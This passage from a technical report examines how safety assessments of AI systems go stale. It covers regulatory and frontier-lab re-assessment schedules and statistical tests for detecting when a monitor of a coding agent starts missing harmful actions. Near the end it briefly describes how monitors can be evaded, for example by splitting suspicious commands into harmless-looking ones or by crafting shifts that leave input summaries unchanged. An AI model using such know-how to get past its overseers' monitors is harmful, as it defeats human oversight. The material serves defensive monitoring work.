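The check is due after 1.3 months, but full use remains better than stopping until 2.1 months have passed. During this grace period of nearly four weeks, a late check is a failure the company should report and fix, but not yet a reason to stop using the system.

### How restricted use changes the choice

Restricted use can be better than both full use and stopping. Let b be the share of the benefit that it keeps and g the share of the harm that it still lets through. Its average monthly value is

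b·(1 − p)·B − g·p·H.

Suppose that limiting the agent to copies of the data, with a person approving its changes, keeps 40% of the benefit and lets through 10% of the harm. With H = 9B, restricted use is better than full use once p exceeds 6.9%, and stopping is better than restricted use once p exceeds 30.8%. Without a check, p reaches these levels after 1.4 months, when the agent should be restricted, and 7.4 months, when it should be stopped. At 2.1 months, full use is worth no more than stopping, but restricted use is still worth $27,000 a month.

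On these figures, the company should restrict the agent within days of missing the check, and can then wait several months before stopping it. This answers much of the objection about safe systems. Most systems whose assessments lapse will be safe, but they will lose only part of their value for a while.

Restricted use can be the best choice only if b is greater than g. If the approval step let through half of the harm, the company would do better to run the agent normally while p was low and stop it once p reached 10%. Testers therefore need to measure in advance how well the restrictions work, because staff who have never had to approve commands may approve them without reading. Some systems have no useful restricted form. A sepsis model, for example, provides no benefit if nobody may act on its alerts. Restricted use also needs a stop date, because a company that is comfortable with it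 could continue for years without doing the check.

### Federal permits to operate

The US government has moved away from putting expiry dates on its approvals of information systems. Before a federal agency uses a system, a senior official accepts its risks by signing an authorization to operate. GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* describes a 14-year-old requirement to reauthorize systems every three years, and the 2014 guidance by Dempsey and colleagues meant to help agencies replace it. Under the older approach, an authorization ends on a set date unless someone renews it, and using the system after that date is unauthorized even if nothing is wrong with it.

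The replacement is ongoing authorization, which relies on the time-driven and event-driven reviews described earlier. The main document on it is now NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, Revision 2, 2018). Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide for practitioners that draws on the NIST document, advises agencies to specify how often the official will review the system instead of setting a termination date. A missed review therefore does not end the permission by itself, and the official has to withdraw it or call for a full reauthorisation.

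FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014) reports that an agency could switch to ongoing authorization only after it had a continuous monitoring process in place and the authorizing official had approved the move. NIST (2021) explains that the 2018 revision relies more heavily on continuous monitoring and adds a specific task for ongoing authorization.

This fits the earlier calculation about silence. When good monitoring finds nothing wrong, that is real evidence, so a fixed end date adds less. An agency whose monitoring exists mainly on paper would also escape the end date, but without that evidence. The same official approves dropping the date and accepts the system's risk, so the rule depends on that official's willingness to refuse. The rule is harder to apply to AI, because a new server vulnerability usually has a public description, while actions the monitor misses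 leave no record until somebody finds them.

### European certificates

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets expiry dates for the certificates that notified bodies issue for some high-risk AI systems. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries designate to assess products. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts for the period it states, up to five years for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices, and up to four years for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, but each one requires a re-assessment. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

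Article 43 of the Act also requires a system that has been through the conformity procedure to go through it again after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This exemption is a legal version of the list of allowed changes that Buhl and colleagues recommend.

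If the certificate expires without an extension, the provider can't rely on it to put further systems on the market. Article 44 does not require existing users to switch their systems off. It also doesn't apply to most uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education, because their providers assess themselves and no notified body issues a certificate that could expire. For those systems, only a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. Four or five years is long for a system that changes often. At λ = 0.05 a month, an assessment would have only a 9% chance of still holding after four years, so keeping it current depends mostly on the modification trigger and the provider's own monitoring.

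Expiry dates can cause shortages if assessors can't keep up, as happened with medical devices in Europe. Regulation 2017/745 tightened the rules and limits certificates to five years. Manufacturers with certificates under the older rules had until May 2024 at the latest to obtain new ones. Notified bodies lacked the capacity to assess all these devices in time, and hospitals faced shortages of devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

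In March 2023 the EU adopted Regulation 2023/607, which extended eligible certificates to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones. The extension applies only if the device still meets the old rules, its design and intended purpose have not changed significantly, and it does not pose an unacceptable risk to health or safety. The manufacturer also had to apply for assessment by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024.

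The EU had in effect replaced a lapse with a permission that continues as long as manufacturers meet validity conditions and show progress towards a new assessment. This was sensible, because it spared manufacturers that were waiting in a queue but not those that never applied. It also made later deadlines less credible, since manufacturers have now seen the EU move one when enough of them would miss it. The extension postponed the reassessments and concentrated their new deadlines at the ends of two calendar years.

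A similar scheme for AI could avoid part of this problem by staggering the renewal dates. With 600 systems each due for renewal every three years, assessors would handle 200 a year if the dates were spread evenly, but all 600 at once if every certificate started on the day the law took effect.

### Anthropic's changing schedule

Frontier AI developers set most of their own re-assessment dates, and Anthropic has published more specific dates than most. In a review of its first year under the three-month rule, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed its most recent round three days late. It said the delay was useful because it allowed better testing, and judged the risk minimal.

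Anthropic did not stop any model after it missed an assessment deadline by three days. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval from three months to six. The new policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for more efficient methods, or after six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. The delay was probably harmless, and six months may well be a better interval than three. But Anthropic itself decided what missing the deadline meant and what the next deadline would be.

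The older policy required a stop when safeguards were inadequate, not when a date passed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a structure that separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and introduced regular risk reports on its models as a group. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments.

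In version 3.4, effective from July 2026, the duty is "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Each report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. If the next report appears six months later, someone who reads the current one just before then may be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic published its first report in February and its second, *Risk Report* (2026), in August, an interval at the long end of the range.

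Two events call for a separate analysis between reports. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. In the second case, the analysis is due within 30 days, and the model can stay in use during that time. Anthropic decides whether either event has occurred, and the word "significantly" gives it a lot of discretion.

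The policy sets no consequence for a late report. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. This review could reveal a missed deadline, but earlier assessments stay in force, however old, until someone acts on that finding.

### Other frontier AI rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its assessment schedule on events. It requires a new assessment for each new frontier model, for an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and for a change in deployment, such as letting users fine-tune the model, that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI treats any single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what the model can do, and reassesses its tests as methods improve. But if it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it checks the information and reviews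 whether its safeguards are sufficient, so a safeguards assessment stands until it is disproved.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches the highest capability level, called Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. This halt depends on a finding about capability, not on the age of an assessment. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by stage, from research to internal deployment and then external deployment.

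Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The February 2025 revision replaced those intervals with a general promise to test regularly, with an alert threshold for each test meant to give enough warning until the next round. Reviewers of the company's safety case on scheming later challenged the assumption that the thresholds would give enough warning.

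The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the approach of listing validity conditions. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model that may pose systemic risk. In the report, the developer must justify why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident or a change in how people use the model. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must update the report before making the changed model available. METR (2025) includes a section on these updates in a template framework that developers can copy.

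The Code also requires developers to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. A developer is exempt if, for example, the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. The exemption for unchanged models seems too generous, because an unchanged model can become riskier when attackers learn new methods. Regular deadlines are most useful for outside changes like this because no engineer at the company causes them.

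California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a very large model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. For models they use internally, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and tell the state about.

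| Rules | Dates | Events that call for new work | If the date passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A risk report every three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | No stated effect on any model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None in its rules on when to test | A new frontier model, a major change in deployment, or an unexpected gain in capability | There is no date to miss |
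| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regular tests at no stated interval | An exceptional increase in a model's capability | There is no exact date to miss |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | Reasonable grounds to think that the justification has been materially undermined | The European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to investigate, fine or restrict |
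| California's SB 53 | A summary every three months or on another schedule, and a yearly framework review | A new or substantially modified model | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a developer can also be penalized for breaking its own published framework, which could make a voluntary date enforceable. This may not apply to Anthropic's risk reports, because the company handles the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks. A late report would breach the law only if those frameworks included the same schedule.

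None of these rules ends permission to use a model because its assessment is old. A missed date can lead to criticism, an investigation or a fine, but the model stays in service until somebody decides otherwise. The rules are much stricter about events than about dates, and the break-even rule partly supports this. If the possible harm is 99 times the benefit, full use would have to stop about six days after each check at λ = 0.05, while a serious re-check may take two months. No practical schedule of re-checks can control such a risk. Controlling it takes a rule like the EU Code's, which requires a deliberate change to be assessed before it is made.

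An expiry date is still the fallback for outside changes that monitoring misses. Expiry dates currently have little force, but shutting down a service with millions of users because its report is a week late would be hard to defend.

A restricted lapse would fit better. A developer that missed its date could keep existing services running but could not release a more capable model, add new tools or open the system to new groups until it published the report. Existing users would lose little, and the developer would have a strong reason to finish. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that such delays are possible, since no incident forced the company to make it. Mathur reports that Amodei has also proposed requiring developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, and allowing regulators to block either step. An overdue assessment of the current models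 could be one of the grounds for blocking either step.

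## Detecting a harmful shift between scheduled checks

Between scheduled checks, the register's comparison of settings catches changes the company makes, but a change in how people use the system shows up only in usage data. The company therefore has to analyse those data too, preferably without frequent false alarms.

### Inputs, outputs or errors

A company can monitor its system's inputs, outputs, or errors. Inputs and outputs take little effort to collect and are available immediately. The company agreed to limit the error rate, but measuring it requires someone to produce labels.

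The monitor's inputs are the coding agent's actions. Comparing February's actions with March's would show the new tool on its first day. The comparison would give the same result even if the monitor handled the tool perfectly, so the result is a good reason for a re-check but not evidence of a higher miss rate.

The outputs are the monitor's flags. Suppose the agent takes a million actions a month, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 1,000 actions, most of them harmless. If the monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 4%, it flags 96 of the harmful actions instead of 99. Nobody would notice three missing flags, because chance alone moves a monthly count of 1,000 by about 30 either way. Outputs are more useful when a shift changes many of them at once, as in the hospitals where the daily share of inpatients with sepsis alerts rose from 9% to 23%.

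### Why tests on inputs report harmless shifts

Statisticians compare two sets of inputs with a two-sample test. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, they conclude that the inputs have changed.

An image or a text consists of thousands of numbers, which makes the usual tests weak or slow. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) therefore reduced each input to a few numbers first. In one version, they ran each image through an existing classifier and kept only the probabilities it assigned to the ten possible classes. For each class, they then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. Because running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, they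 required a p-value below 0.5% from at least one of them. In another version, they trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the inputs have changed.

They tried these and other versions on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered in ways such as adding noise or removing examples of one class. The samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images. Testing the existing classifier's outputs worked best overall.

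All such tests look for any difference between the two distributions, and a system in use nearly always has one. Suppose Python's share of the agent's actions rises from 20% to 22%. In two samples of 10,000 actions, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level would almost certainly flag it. If the monitor is equally good at Python and Java, the difference is real but doesn't matter in practice. Collecting more data makes this problem worse because the test then detects even smaller differences. The 5% level limits how often the test flags a change when nothing has changed, but it doesn't limit how often the test flags harmless changes.

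Rabanser and colleagues suggested a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. The classifier that separates old inputs from new ones can also rank the new inputs by how confident it is that they are new. A person labels the top-ranked inputs, and the company checks whether its system handles them correctly. For the monitor, this would send auditors to actions that use the new tool. It wouldn't give them the overall miss rate, because they would be checking the most unusual actions and not a random sample.

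### The cost of looking every week

A company that wants to find a shift early has to test often, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the company runs an independent test every week at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The usual correction divides the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each week. This keeps the chance of a false alarm in the year below 5%. But a weekly result must then be 3.1 standard errors from normal to raise an alarm, instead of 1.6, so a moderate shift could go unnoticed for a long time.

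Weekly tests often reuse data from earlier weeks, so they are not independent. False alarms still accumulate, though more slowly than they would across independent tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks using random yes-or-no results and a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data grew to 1,000 results, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the calculations corrected the excess, but gave much looser bounds than a method designed for continuous use.

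### A test that allows a look after every result

A sequential test lets the company check the evidence after every result and stop as soon as it is strong enough. The classic example is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, which compares how likely the results so far are under two hypotheses. For the monitor, one hypothesis could be that it misses 2% of harmful actions, the accepted limit, and the other that it misses 4%.

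Auditors keep a running total that starts at 1. They multiply it by 0.04/0.02 = 2 after each miss and by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, after each catch. This is because a miss is twice as likely under the 4% hypothesis as under the 2% hypothesis, while a catch is slightly less likely. The auditors raise the alarm when the total reaches 20.

The number 20 comes from Ville's inequality. It implies that a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. If a gambler who stopped on reaching $20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average outcome would be above $1, which is impossible in fair games.

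At a miss rate of exactly 2%, the auditors' total is such a game. The average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1.

If the miss rate is below 2%, the average multiplier is below 1, and the total is even less likely to reach 20. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% across all looks combined.

If the miss rate is 4%, the logarithm of the total grows on average by

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

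per audited action. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 380 harmful actions, or 38 days if the auditors find ten a day. This is Wald's approximation. The last doubling usually takes the total somewhat past 20, which adds about three days to the average. Individual runs also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of over a month.

Choosing 4% as the alternative makes the test slow to detect smaller increases. At a true rate of 3%, the alarm would take more than a year, and below about 2.9% the total tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. If the auditors test against 3% instead, they need about 135 days to detect a rate of 3%, rather than more than a year, and about 47 days to detect a rate of 4%. The alternative should be close to the smallest excess that the company would want to act on.

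Keeping separate totals for different kinds of action can reveal a harmful shift sooner, but someone has to know which kinds are worth separating. In March the monitor misses 16% of the harmful actions that go through the new tool and 1% of the others. Suppose the auditors keep one total for each group and raise the alarm when either reaches 40, so that the two chances of a false alarm still add up to 5%. The total for the new tool reaches that threshold after about 40 audited actions. Two of the ten actions audited each day use the tool, so the alarm comes after about 20 days.

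### A change after months of good results

These calculations assume that the auditors start counting on the day the monitor gets worse. If they start after the January report, two months at a miss rate of 1% shrink the total to about 0.0003. When the new tool arrives in March, the total has to climb from that low value, so the alarm comes about 140 days later, in July, after the assessment has expired.

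A simple remedy, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), is to set the total back to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Detecting a rise to 4% then takes, on average, at most about 290 audited actions, however many good months came before it.

The drawback is that Ville's limit no longer applies. A company that keeps monitoring will eventually get a false alarm, so the useful measure is the average time until one occurs. If the miss rate stayed at exactly 2%, the average would be about 3,300 audited actions, or 11 months. At the January rate of 1%, it would be decades. For long-term monitoring, this trade-off seems much better than the original test's.

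### Where the labels come from

The auditors need ten harmful actions a day, with a record of whether the monitor caught each one. Testers already know the right answers for planted test cases, but none of the January cases uses the new tool, so rerunning them would only repeat the January results. The same 20 misses and 1,980 catches would reduce the auditors' total to about two trillionths, which would look like overwhelming evidence of safety while the monitor was missing 4% of real harmful actions. Planted cases that use the new tool would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to write them.

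Finding harmful actions in real use is hard. Auditors who read only what the monitor flagged will never find the harmful actions it missed. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, auditors sampling at random would have to read about 100,000 actions a day to find ten harmful ones. The company could have a slower, more capable model select suspicious actions for people to read, but the audit would not include any action that this model also missed. Even if the auditors found every harmful action, an agent that produces only 100 a month would take nearly four months to produce 380.

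A general method by Podkopaev and Ramdas uses labels throughout. Researchers have developed several methods that need fewer labels or none, and most of these build on it.

### A general test with true labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the average error since monitoring began with the error rate at the assessment. From the assessment data, they calculate an upper bound on the original error rate. From the labelled cases in use, they calculate a lower bound on the current average that is valid at every look. They raise the alarm when

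lower bound in use > upper bound at assessment + tolerance.

The tolerance is the increase the company is willing to ignore. The company can also replace the whole right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as a 2% miss rate. Unlike Wald's test, the method doesn't need a specific alternative such as 4%. It requires independent cases and a measure of error with a known maximum, but the cases may change over time in any way.

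In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10%. The only distortion that consistently caused an alarm was moving the digit within the image, although to a person this looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, they added three densities of fog to photographs and monitored a model that gives a set of possible labels for each image. Only the densest fog consistently did enough harm to exceed a tolerance of five percentage points. A test on inputs could correctly have reported all of these changes.

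The method averages over all actions since the start, so it is slow to reveal a late change. If the monitor missed 1% of harmful actions for m actions and 4% from then on, the average would exceed 2% only after another m/2 actions. After a good year, that would take six months, and longer once statistical uncertainty is included. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that addresses this by, in effect, starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm as soon as any one of the tests does.

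### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use another model to label most of the cases and a few true labels to correct its mistakes. Suppose the labelling model checks 1,500 harmful actions and finds that the monitor missed 3% of them. On another 100 harmful actions, auditors find five misses and the labelling model finds four. Its estimate there was one percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 4%) = 4%.

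The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the labelling model is poor, so the false alarm guarantee holds whatever that model's quality. A good labelling model reduces the random variation in the estimate, which allows an earlier alarm. A poor one gives little or no benefit and can delay the alarm, because combining the two sources widens the range of possible values that the bounds must allow for. To limit this, the method weights the synthetic labels by how well they have matched the true ones so far.

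The researchers used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy photographs, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, using only the true labels, raised it at about step 800. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

In another experiment, the monitored system was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from several standard tests. From step 200, the questions included some that it couldn't answer. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. The choice of labelling model made more difference. With adaptive weights, the average time to the alarm fell from 509 steps with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, to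 450 with GPT-4.1.

These gains are useful but modest, because the synthetic labels saved about 30 of the 250 steps the test would otherwise have taken after the limit was passed. Most experiments also allowed a false alarm probability of up to 25%, which many companies would find too high. Lowering that maximum would lengthen the delays.

The true labels must also come from a random sample of the same cases. If auditors label mainly the harmful actions that are easy to find, they will correct the labelling model's mistakes on those actions but not on the others.

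### A model that predicts errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use no labels after deployment. They train a second model, the error estimator, to predict from an input how large the main model's error will be. The estimator only has to give higher values to cases with larger errors, so its predictions don't need to be accurate. Using labelled data from the assessment, they choose a threshold above which they mark a case as a probable large error, so that at most 20% of the marks are wrong. After deployment, they count the marked cases and subtract the proportion they expect to be wrong.

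Suppose that at the assessment the estimator correctly marked 8% of all cases as large errors and wrongly marked another 2%. If it later marks 15% of cases, the method subtracts the 2% and infers that at least 13% are now large errors. This holds only if wrong marks have not become more common. If the new cases merely resemble the old difficult ones, the whole increase may be wrong marks, which would make the alarm false.

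In the researchers' experiments, the assumption that wrong marks don't become more common held only about half the time. When it failed, wrong marks usually rose by less than one percentage point as a share of all cases. That increase is small, but it means the guarantee is approximate.

In tests on 7,273 artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, the marking method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which averages the predicted errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. It is unclear which version this comparison favours, because each had its own standard for harm. The marking method with true errors counted 2,971 of the shifts as harmful, while the averaging method counted 1,218.

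A test on US census data was closer to real use. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and to data up to 2018. The method detected only 48% of the harmful changes, though just 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

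On the health data, a competing method called Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts in the largest samples, compared with 74% for the error estimator. But 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of the error estimator's.

An error estimator can recognise only the kinds of error in its training data. An estimator for the monitor would learn from 20 misses from January, none of which involved the new tool. It might mark the new actions because they look unusual, but the company could not tell from the January data whether it would.

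### Telling a change in inputs from a change in the right answers

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different kind of sequential test, the conformal test martingale. For each new labelled case, the test measures how far the prediction was from the truth and ranks this error among those from the assessment. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test keeps a running total designed to grow when some ranks occur more often than others, and Ville's inequality applies to this total.

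The standard form of this test also reacts to harmless shifts. WATCH therefore gives more weight to the assessment cases that resemble the current inputs. If a hospital's patients become younger, for instance, it compares the new errors mainly with the earlier errors on young patients. A second test, which uses only the inputs, without labels, determines when this reweighting should begin.

The two tests together also suggest a cause. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the main test does, the cause is probably concept shift.

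In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of people in a medical spending survey in a way that didn't make the predictions less reliable. The standard test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In tests with photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when a minority of images had slightly altered brightness or when 60% had a moderate alteration, but it did when 70% had a severe one.

The researchers then introduced concept shifts and counted the cases between each shift and the alarm. The first two columns of results are for tests with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last two are for versions designed for late changes, which run for at least 20,000 cases on average before a false alarm.

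| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, late changes | Podkopaev and Ramdas, late changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the shift three to five times as fast as the other method under the 1% limit. In the versions for late changes, which suit long-term monitoring better, it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data. It did need much less computing time there, because the other method's computation grows with the square of the number of cases.

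Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem after publishing earlier versions. It now assumes that new data may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. They say that this assumption holds in their experimental setting, so the results above remain valid.

WATCH is more useful for identifying what kind of change has occurred than for deciding whether an assessment still meets its limit, because it doesn't test whether the error rate is above a limit. A company can't set it to ignore miss rates below 2%, and a concept shift that improved the monitor could also raise an alarm. The reweighting also fails when the new inputs resemble nothing in the assessment, as with the coding agent's new tool. In that case WATCH should raise an alarm, but only after auditors have labelled enough of the new actions.

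Podkopaev and Ramdas reported a further weakness of standard conformal tests. In a simulation, one class made up 25% of cases at the assessment and 75% in use, which seriously reduced accuracy. A test run only on data from after the change did not detect the shift, because those data were consistent with each other. Even with 100 earlier cases for comparison, most runs failed to detect it. Such a test needs plenty of labelled data from the assessment itself, because otherwise the harmful state may become its baseline.

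### Concept shift and late labels

No method, including the error estimator, can detect a pure concept shift from inputs alone, because the inputs stay the same. Suppose the company decides in April that copying customer data to a test server is no longer acceptable. The monitor was trained on the old rule, so it still doesn't flag such copying, and only someone who applies the new rule to recent actions will find the misses.

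Concept shift often comes with other changes that are visible in the inputs, so monitoring the inputs is still worthwhile. But a company with no labels should say in its assessment that it can't detect concept shift, and should schedule its next check earlier.

Late labels delay the alarm by at least as long as they take to arrive. If auditors need 30 days to establish whether an action was harmful, the 38-day test takes 68 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method can process labels in delayed batches without raising the false alarm rate, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

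The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. Someone will notice a deleted database within hours, while a copied password may stay undiscovered for months. If the monitor gets worse at spotting copied passwords, the early labels will make it look better than it is. The auditors can avoid this by waiting to count a week's labels until they have them for nearly all of that week's actions.

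### Rare disasters and people who adapt

Sequential tests are of little use for the worst harms. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the rate of catastrophic actions from one to ten in 100 million. Each catastrophe multiplies the total by ten, and every uneventful action shrinks it slightly, so the total can't reach 20 before the second catastrophe. At a million actions a month, the alarm would take more than two years on average. The company has to watch for a more common event that tends to come first, such as an attempt that another safeguard stopped, and it needs a reason to think the two are connected.

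People who adapt to the monitor can choose actions that the test won't detect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that reducing each input to a few numbers gives many different inputs the same summary, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the summaries unchanged. They think such a shift is unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't offer their method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

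If programmers split suspicious commands into harmless-looking ones, the inputs and the number of flags would not change much. Audits of randomly chosen actions are harder to avoid, provided that the programmers can't predict when the audits will happen or which actions they will cover, and that the auditors read whole sequences of commands.

Ville's inequality still limits false alarms in all these cases, as long as the labels are correct and the miss rate is within the limit. It doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a harmful shift, so a company has to try the test to find out whether it does. The company could have testers secretly send the monitor a new kind of harmful action, make sure that this can't cause damage, and count the days until the auditors raise the alarm.

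## Re-checking after an alarm or at the due date

An alarm, a trigger or the due date may start a re-check. None of these shows whether the assessment still holds. Finding out can take weeks, and the system may be doing harm during that time, so the order of the steps matters.

Suppose the coding company never blocked the tool for changing cloud server settings. The agent has used it since early March, and after about 20 days the auditors' running total for that tool triggers the alarm.

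### From the alarm to its cause

The company should limit exposure before it knows whether the alarm is real. It can block the new tool or have a person approve each use. If the agent attempts 100 harmful actions a month, 20 of them through the tool, the monitor misses about 3.2 of those 20 and 0.8 of the other 80. Blocking the tool would prevent four fifths of the missed actions, unless the agent attempts them another way.

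Restricting the agent on an unconfirmed alarm is usually reasonable. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a harmful shift this month, and the alarm sounds 80% of the time after such a shift and 5% of the time otherwise. After an alarm, the chance of a harmful shift is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

If the chance beforehand was only 2%, it is now 25%. Both figures are well above 10%, the point where full use stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example, in which the harm was nine times the benefit. If there has been no alarm, a re-check that starts before the due date can skip this step as long as it finishes on time.

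More than a third of the alarms in the first case would still be false, so the company has to check whether this one is real. The auditors first look for ordinary mistakes, such as duplicate records, a logging fault or a colleague who applied the wrong definition of "harmful". Then they need fresh cases. The cases that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the problem, because the auditors stopped counting when misses were unusually frequent.

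The testers therefore write 200 new harmful actions that use the tool and run them where they can't do damage. The monitor misses 32, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 22%. If they had tried only ten actions, they would have had a 17% chance of seeing no misses, and the company might have dismissed a real alarm.

To find which condition changed, the company compares its register of conditions with the current settings and sorts the recent misses by tool, programming language, user group and date. It also runs the saved January actions through the monitor again to see whether the monitor has changed. If two things changed in the same week, testers can reverse one at a time, much as Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without one instruction.

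If every condition in the register still holds, the register lacks one, and the company doesn't know how far the problem extends.

### How much to test again

A partial re-test covers only the claims that the change affects. It is quicker, so the company is more likely to do it, and it concentrates testing on the claims in doubt. If the testers spread 2,000 cases over all harmful actions in proportion to their frequency, only 400 would use the new tool. A partial re-test could use all 2,000 for the tool and measure its miss rate more than twice as precisely.

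A partial re-test relies on someone's judgement about what the change did not affect. The new tool might have changed how the agent uses its old ones, for example if the agent now prepares a deletion with one tool and carries it out with another. Testers can check for this with little extra work by including some cases that should be unaffected. With 300 older-style harmful actions, they should see about three misses if the January miss rate of 1% still holds and about twelve if it has risen to 4%.

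Small errors of judgement also add up over several partial re-tests. If each re-test has a 3% chance of missing a harmful change, the chance that at least one of ten misses one is 26%. A full re-test starts again from the current system and can find what the partial ones missed.

A partial re-test seems sensible when the company knows the cause, has a reliable record of which claims depend on it, and has done a full re-test fairly recently. If any of these is missing, a full re-test is safer. Before it sees the results, the company should also write down which decision each possible result would lead to.

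| Decision | When it fits | What it means for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | New evidence supports the whole claim | The assessment covers the new tool too, with a new expiry date |
| Narrow | New evidence supports part of the claim | The assessment covers only the older tools, and the new one stays blocked |
| Restrict | The claim holds only with a further safeguard | A person approves every use of the new tool |
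| Withdraw | No useful form of the claim has enough support | The agent stops until the company has a new assessment |

With a miss rate of 16% through the new tool, the company can't renew. Narrowing is the simplest choice. If programmers need the tool, the company could restrict it instead, but the staff who approve its use would have to stop at least 62.5% of the harmful actions that the monitor misses there. That would bring the overall rate down to

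0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 16% × 0.375 = 2%.

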